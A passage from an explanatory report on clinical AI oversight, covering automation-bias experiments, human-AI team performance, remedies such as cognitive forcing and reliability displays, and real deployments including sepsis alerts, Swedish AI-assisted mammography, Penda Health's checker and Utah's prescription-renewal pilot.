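| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions improved accuracy. The drop is still too large to ignore, and the most experienced group read fewer than half of these mammograms correctly.

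Experience gave better protection against the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries of the brain. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of one set of scans as unremarkable. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on those scans, the figure fell to 23.3%. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The experts' task may also have been easier than in the mammography study, because a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, while a BI-RADS rating sums up the whole image.

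An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A dosing tool could have a similar effect if it failed to recommend vasopressin, because a doctor used to its prompts might not consider the drug.

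In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This is another reason not to rely on second signatures.

### Physicians given faulty advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which training in how AI works did not prevent automation bias. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half received the advice unchanged, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

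| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered reasoning scores in the other three by about 28 points. The physicians did not have to look at the advice, so giving clinicians a choice about using an AI does not by itself protect them from its errors.

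The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. As Sánchez points out, it also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped somewhat or not at all.

### When a clinician and an AI beat the better of the two

Doctors often do better with AI than without it, but still worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

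*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores to make studies with different measures comparable. A positive value favours the human-AI pair.

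| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |

In one of these experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 55% accurate and the pair 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, as AI becomes better than doctors at a task, doctors will be worse at picking out its mistakes,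 and their supervision will be less useful.

A more exact condition comes from the definitions in Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. They record whether the human's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are each right or wrong. Assume that when the human and the AI agree, the final decision is the one they agree on. Only the disagreements matter then, and the pair beats the AI when:

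P(human right, AI wrong, final right) > P(human wrong, AI right, final wrong)

The pair beats the human when:

P(human wrong, AI right, final right) > P(human right, AI wrong, final wrong)

For a human and an AI together to outperform either one alone, they must make different mistakes, and the human must often recognise which of them is right. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a dominance trap, in which people are less willing to correct an AI that performs much better than they do. But some pairs outperformed both members despite automation bias, provided that the human's and the AI's errors were sufficiently unrelated.

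Later reviews of clinical studies broadly agree with Vaccaro and colleagues. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of language models. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, physicians with a model scored 4.9 points higher on average. But Wang and colleagues would expect results in a new setting to range from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular hospital. Physicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

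### Physicians who resisted most of the wrong advice

The best results for clinicians' ability to resist errors come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer from an AI called CORA and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

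The published counts make it possible to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians gave 521 right answers alone and 608 with CORA, but CORA alone gave 644. The 64.6% figure covers only the 48 decisions where the physician already knew the answer. Across all 92 of CORA's wrong answers, the physicians finished with the right answer in 31, or 34%. They also finished with the wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right.

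That does not mean a clinic should let CORA decide alone. The questions were multiple-choice exam items, whereas a clinician has to diagnose a patient's rash without a list of possible answers. The physicians also had a second chance at each question, so some might have corrected themselves without any AI.

Other studies have found that people and AI together can outperform either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care in intensive care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were high for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 64.6% for physicians' own texts and 53.3% for the AI's texts. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI pairs are better suited to creating content than to making decisions. However, the raters judged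 the quality of the texts, not how many planted errors the physicians had found.

Several differences could explain why some groups did better than others:

- **The task.** A doctor can check a written draft or a marked spot on a scan against what she can see. She may have no easy way to check a rating of a whole mammogram. The intensive care doctors in the eye-tracking study resisted extreme doses, which they could recognise from the number alone.
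- **Expertise.** Chanda and colleagues tested physicians in their own field, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. More than a third of the participants in the heart-sound study were still students.
- **The error rate.** CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, compared with 30% of the later mammography suggestions and half of the cases in the faulty-advice trial.
- **The number of options.** A participant who rejects a wrong answer about a heart sound has automatically found the right one. A radiologist who rejects a BI-RADS rating still has to choose among the others.

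These differences come from comparing separate studies, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The catch rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate on another. To find out how often its own staff would catch the dosing tool's errors, a hospital would need to run a simulation with them and plant the kind of errors it fears, such as the doubling from 0.15 to 0.30.

### Remedies for automation bias

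The evidence for cognitive forcing in medicine, where clinicians record a judgement before seeing the AI's output, is weak. It failed in the heart-sound study, and Peng Liu and colleagues found smaller benefits when clinicians judged a case first than when they saw the case and the AI's output together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 physicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

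The order in which the doctor and the AI answer can also bias the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it did not reliably do so. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that, in 58 sampled cases, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A doctor might take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly reflects the doctor's own answer. Designers can avoid this by hiding the doctor's answer from the model until the model has finished.

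Cognitive forcing still has some uses. It gives a hospital a record of what clinicians thought before the AI influenced them. Without such a record, the heart-sound study could not have shown that the AI was making people's judgments worse. Cognitive forcing may also help clinicians keep their diagnostic skills.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from displaying the AI's confidence, but a newer trial found a benefit from showing physicians how reliable each recommendation was (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green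 light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the strongest evidence for any remedy here, because the researchers assigned the remedy at random and included wrong advice. It doesn't show which part of the display worked. The method may also catch planted errors better than natural ones, because the three other models can probably spot a mistake that a researcher inserted but may share one that ChatGPT makes by itself. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a comparison on 2,133 cases in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. If the display shows a green light for a shared mistake, it could make a doctor less careful.

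In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were more likely to adopt CORA's correct answers, but also to abandon their own correct answers, when they thought a citation supported CORA. When physicians started with the wrong answer and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of decisions if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% if they didn't. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92.0% of decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA, but only 34.8% if one did. That last figure is imprecise because it represents 8 of 23 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. A cited passage can discuss the right disease without supporting the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that distinguish relevance from support.

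Clinicians may be able to learn when an AI is wrong if they get feedback on what the right answer was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed and found that only ten gave participants this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its credible interval included zero. None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so something else about these studies may explain the difference.

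Feedback is practical for a radiologist who can see biopsy results a week later. It is much harder to provide to a doctor using a dosing tool, because the doctor never learns what another dose would have done.

**Showing advice only when it is likely to help.** In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance did not improve average accuracy, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, although it was more accurate than most of them. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI output made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would avoid some harmful advice but, like other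 deferral systems, would leave the AI's confident readings unchecked.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* used calculation to combine independent diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups outperformed individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to humans and AI making systematically different errors. The method prevents anyone from abandoning a correct answer after seeing the AI's. But it takes the final decision away from the clinician, so it is more an alternative to override than a way to improve it. It would suit a diagnosis that can wait for several opinions better than an urgent problem such as falling blood pressure at night.

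Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect a malfunction. The earlier arithmetic supports this, since a doctor who sees ten cases can't reliably tell two disagreements from four. If the system malfunctioned, a hospital that compared 1,000 of its doctors' independent answers with the AI's would see disagreements rise from about 224 to 440, which is hard to miss. This works only if doctors record their answers before they see the AI's, so cognitive forcing could help the hospital notice a failing system even if it doesn't help the doctor with an individual patient.

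### Tired clinicians, rare errors and real patients

Rare errors are difficult to study in a laboratory. If the heart-sound AI had been right 99% of the time, the 48 participants would have received about 19 wrong recommendations across their 1,920 classifications, and most participants would have received none. Researchers therefore make errors common. Frequent errors may make participants more alert, in which case these catch rates would be too optimistic for a tool that fails once a month. Months of good advice could also make clinicians more trusting than ten correct mammogram readings did.

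A session of half an hour or an hour can't reproduce conditions eleven hours into a night shift. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder. Most of these studies also used written cases or recordings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by testing a system that offered suggestions aloud while physicians interviewed simulated patients, and it also reported signs of overreliance.

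Clinicians might catch more errors in real care than in experiments, because they can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague. They may also take more care when a mistake could kill someone than in an experiment, where they know that no patient will suffer if they accept bad advice.

A little evidence comes from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by those who had not. Statistical classification could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the AI. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught. Researchers can't ethically plant a dangerous recommendation in a real patient's care, so to study rare and serious errors they have to rely on simulations and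 the records of systems already in use.

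## What happened in hospitals and clinics

Records from hospitals can show how staff respond to an AI system and what happens to patients, which laboratory experiments can't. The records are harder to interpret, because hospitals rarely assign a system at random, and a hospital that plans its oversight well probably does other things well too.

### Two early sepsis alerts

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, with an alert threshold of 6 out of 100. Its score reached that threshold in 6,971 stays (18%), but the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%).

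University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 12% of the patients the tool flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. Even this overstates the benefit, because doctors were already treating many of those patients. The tool flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one who might have been treated sooner because of the alert.

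Epic had reported an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. On this scale, which the pneumonia researchers also used, 0.5 is no better than chance. Much of the gap came from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), an opinion article, cites another evaluation in which the figure fell to 53% when only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture were counted. The model seems to have learned partly to recognise when doctors were already worried, so it would be little help in finding cases they hadn't yet noticed.

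Johns Hopkins University developed the other alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It is designed so that when it flags a patient, clinicians open a page and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed hospital that had previously used a simpler pop-up alert. The clinicians saw TREWS as a partner, not a substitute for their own judgement, and had come to trust it through experience without needing to understand the machine learning.

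| Measure | Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan | TREWS at five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | About 25% |
| Clinicians' response | Not measured | Evaluated 89% of alerts, 73% within three hours |
| Clinicians' verdict | Not measured | Confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated |

TREWS also seems to have interrupted staff less often. It flagged about 32,000 patient encounters, or about 4% if these came from the roughly 764,000 encounters reported in *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news item from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

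Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not assign patients at random, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. It compared prompt with slower responses to the same alert, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may confirm an alert fastest when the symptoms are obvious, or when the ward is quiet and every patient gets better care, and adjustment can correct for such differences only if somebody recorded them.

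The table is not a fair contest between the two systems either:

- The Michigan team asked whether the model's scores were accurate, while the Johns Hopkins studies also asked what clinicians did about the alerts.
- The studies defined sepsis differently and had different rules about which alerts counted as early enough.
- The Michigan data came from one large academic centre. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, so Michigan's 0.63 was neither the best nor the worst.
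- The Michigan team was checking another organisation's product, while Johns Hopkins researchers were studying their own.

Mirugwe thinks that designing TREWS with nurses and intensive care doctors was a major contributor to the gap, though not the only one. As evidence of what happens without such collaboration, he cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Johns Hopkins clinicians evaluated 89% of theirs. The difference is large enough to suggest that workflow matters, but it's unclear how much comes from a well-designed page and how much from more accurate alerts, because clinicians who find that most alerts are wrong will stop reading them, however well the page fits their work.

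### How both alerts have changed

Epic released a second version of its model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

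Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare both on the same patients. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version did better at every site and every alert threshold.

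To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis.

| Measure for the new Epic model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold needed, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians' first action | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
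| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Copying another hospital's settings is risky. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed even more than the 40% of cases it already missed there. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

The last row matters because the model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the count was available. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a hospital that relied on the 60% figure would overestimate how many cases the model would catch.

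Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total number of alerts. As expected, it did not make the remaining alerts more accurate, because silencing only filters the model's output. They did not test whether the new model saved lives.

On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which CIDRAP describes as the commercial form of TREWS. In the validation study summarised by FDA (2026), physicians judged which of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals involved sepsis, after software had screened out the clearly negative ones. The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters (79.4%). Bayesian Health had set a target in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, based on its overall performance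 and its equivalence to an earlier sepsis product.

Of the device's 1,895 individual flags, 11.7% were correct. It also flagged 784 encounters without sepsis, so about one in five flagged encounters was a real case. That is close to the new Epic model's figures, and the two products now look more alike than their predecessors did. But the FDA study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, while Wong and colleagues discarded every prediction made after onset. The Bayesian device could therefore get credit for a flag ten hours after onset, even though a flag that late would do little for the patient.

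With either product, clinicians have to reject roughly four flagged patients for each one they treat. Overriding the system becomes routine, and they may also dismiss the patient who needs treatment. Bayesian Health has a plan to monitor the device's performance, investigate any decline and tell users about it, so at least some of the continuing oversight was in place before the clearance.

### AI that decides how many radiologists read a mammogram

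In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022, tested using AI risk scores to choose which mammograms got a second reading. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, the highest risk. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Unlike in a deferral system, a radiologist still read every mammogram.

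| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds, are the best check on whether the single reading was safe, because they include the tumours that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%, which is within the trial's acceptable limit of 20%. The result therefore shows that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, but not that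 it reduced interval cancers.

This trial is the best evidence from real patients that planned oversight can reduce work without reducing safety. It assigned women at random and followed them for two years, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. However, some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. It also tested only one AI system in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. In the experiments on mammography and brain scans, inexperienced readers followed wrong suggestions more often, so a clinic with junior staff could get worse results from the same software.

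In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials, and three had been studied for patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Such a search can miss trials that don't name the product, but it would have to miss a great many to change the finding that outcome studies are rare.

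### A language-model check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work, whereas clinicians usually check the AI's. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record at set points during a visit, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis, and then shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means the model has found no problem, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore. After a red light, the clinician has to read the warning before going on, but still makes the decision.

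Two features of this design address problems found in the experiments. The tool uses cognitive forcing, and it interrupts clinicians only when it finds something serious, so they don't have to read its feedback on minor cases.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the research team included OpenAI staff. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 20% of a clinic's visits involved a diagnostic error, the expected share with the tool would be about 17%.

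The improvement depended on coaching staff as well as on the software. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red warning that the clinician had not resolved. Penda then had colleagues who championed the tool coach other staff, and tracked how staff responded to the tool. The share fell to about 20%. A hospital that installed the same software without this effort might see much less improvement.

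The reviewers judged care from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study needs a very large number of patients to detect an effect on recovery. PATH, a global health organisation, set up a randomised trial with Penda to measure patients' outcomes directly.

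### Staged approval for prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state allowed this under a programme that can relax existing rules for supervised trials of AI. The system handles about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants for attention deficit disorder. It asks patients questions like those a doctor would ask and passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

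This is bounded delegated action (A3 on the A0 to A4 scale), but the system had to start at a lower level. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could issue renewals in that class by itself. The list of medicines, the referral of uncertain cases and the initial check are built-in safeguards.

A check of 250 renewals can catch an AI that fails often, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. An AI that makes a serious mistake in one renewal out of every 500 has about a 61% chance of getting through 250 without making one. Even a perfect record over 250 renewals is statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%. Rare mistakes may appear only later, when nobody is approving each case, so continued sampling of the AI's renewals matters more than the first stage.

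Doctronic also reported that its AI had agreed with physicians on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four. The figure doesn't show who was right in those four, or whether the AI and the physicians made the same mistakes in others. Urgent care also differs from prescription renewal. A patient asking for more blood pressure tablets may feel well while her kidneys are getting worse, and a conversation about symptoms won't reveal that. A designer could require a recent kidney test before certain renewals, which would protect patients without relying on anyone to notice the risk.

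### Changing what a care-allocation algorithm predicted

US health systems use software to decide which patients should receive extra help with complex illnesses, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the software gave the same risk score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

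The software accurately predicted future medical costs for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The cost predictions therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. If the software had selected patients by health instead, the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

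This arrangement already had a human in the loop. The software referred patients with somewhat lower scores to their primary care doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor sees one patient's score at a time, and a score that is slightly too low looks ordinary. The pattern is visible only when someone compares thousands of patients.

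The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a repair. They kept the same kind of data but changed the target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. In a national set of 3.7 million patients, Black patients with high scores originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The change cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures come from recalculated scores, so they don't show how many patients received better care.

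The repair changed the design rather than adding a warning label or an extra sign-off, but it came years after health systems had started using such software. For its second sepsis model, Epic similarly replaced a target based on billing with a clinical one and retrained the model. Epic also changed other things, including the type of model, so nobody can credit the whole improvement to the new target. In both cases, outsiders with access to patient records found the problem. A hospital that told its doctors to "watch for bias" would not have changed the scores, and only the manufacturer could fix the problem for every customer.

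### Injury reports about a surgical navigation device

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI to the device in 2021. The FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards, according to the February 2026 Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*.

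At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Reuters, and most cases allegedly involved errors about where an instrument was. In one, spinal fluid leaked from a patient's nose. In another, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued. One alleges that the product was safer before the AI was added. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any of the injuries.

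Reports to the FDA cannot settle this dispute. Manufacturers, hospitals and patients can file a report without establishing what went wrong, several reports may describe the same event, and many events are never reported. The reports also don't show how often the device was used. If, for illustration, surgeons used it in 10,000 operations before the change and 100,000 after it, a fourteenfold increase in reports, from 7 to 100, would raise the rate by less than half, from 0.7 to 1.0 per 1,000 operations. Publicity about the lawsuits could account for some of that rise.

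The reports are enough to justify an investigation. An investigator could retrieve the device's logs for each operation, check whether the AI function was on, and compare the displayed position of the instrument with scans taken after surgery. If the errors occurred mainly with the AI function on, the case against it would be much stronger.

An override may offer little protection in some settings. A surgeon can ignore the navigation screen, but she uses it because bone and tissue hide what lies ahead. If the screen shows the instrument a few millimetres from its true position, she may have no other sign of the error until she has damaged something. The operators of the Therac-25 had the same difficulty with a display that showed a low dose. The safeguard would have to come from the device itself, perhaps by checking the position in a second, independent way and blanking the display when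 the two readings differ.

### Oversight after launch

In November 2026 a physician's news site reported on a review of 12 clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use (Yesil, 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*). The researchers responded with a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

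Yesil's article doesn't name the review, which makes its claims hard to check, and its headline overstates the finding. A team can publish a paper about a deployment without describing who attends the monthly review meeting. Papers also tend to appear soon after a launch, before there is much continuing oversight to describe. Even if the 12 deployments were a random sample, finding none that reported such a mechanism would be compatible with as many as 22% of all deployments reporting one. The finding suggests that researchers seldom report continuing oversight, but it doesn't prove that hospitals lack it.

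Other work suggests that the gap is real. Agyei (2026) argues in *Beyond the algorithm* that health systems do not always make clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI, citing the first Epic model and the care-allocation algorithm. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers have argued for monitoring long enough and should now work out how to do it. Hospitals still need to know which measurements should trigger action, and how to check a model when the correct answer arrives late or not at all.

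An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the alerts were right. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found that clinicians overrode between 12% and 38% of alerts in the four studies that reported a figure. A rate of 38% would be alarming for a tool whose alerts are nearly always right, but for a sepsis alert that is wrong about 80% of the time, it would mean that staff were accepting many false alarms. To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to look up what happened to the patients.

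Continuing oversight of one AI system helped an English hospital trust prepare to launch others. While introducing an AI system that detects fractures, the trust studied cases in which clinicians and the AI disagreed, and ran repeated small tests of workflow changes. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff turned the recurring problems into a checklist to complete before launching any AI system. The trust has since used the checklist on other projects, including AI for chest disease. Nobody has yet tested the checklist independently, but the trust can turn a problem it had to fix in the fracture system into a requirement for the next product it buys.

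### Loss of skill after using AI

A clinician can catch an AI system's errors only if she can still do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined whether this ability declines after doctors start using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, their doctors did some procedures with it and some without it.

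| Procedures | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in unaided procedures fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the highlights become less attentive without them.

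Critics replied that the study can't establish the cause. Nobody assigned patients at random to the periods or to the unaided group. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies after the AI arrived. The total in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer growths with or without AI. Each period lasted only three months, a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures.

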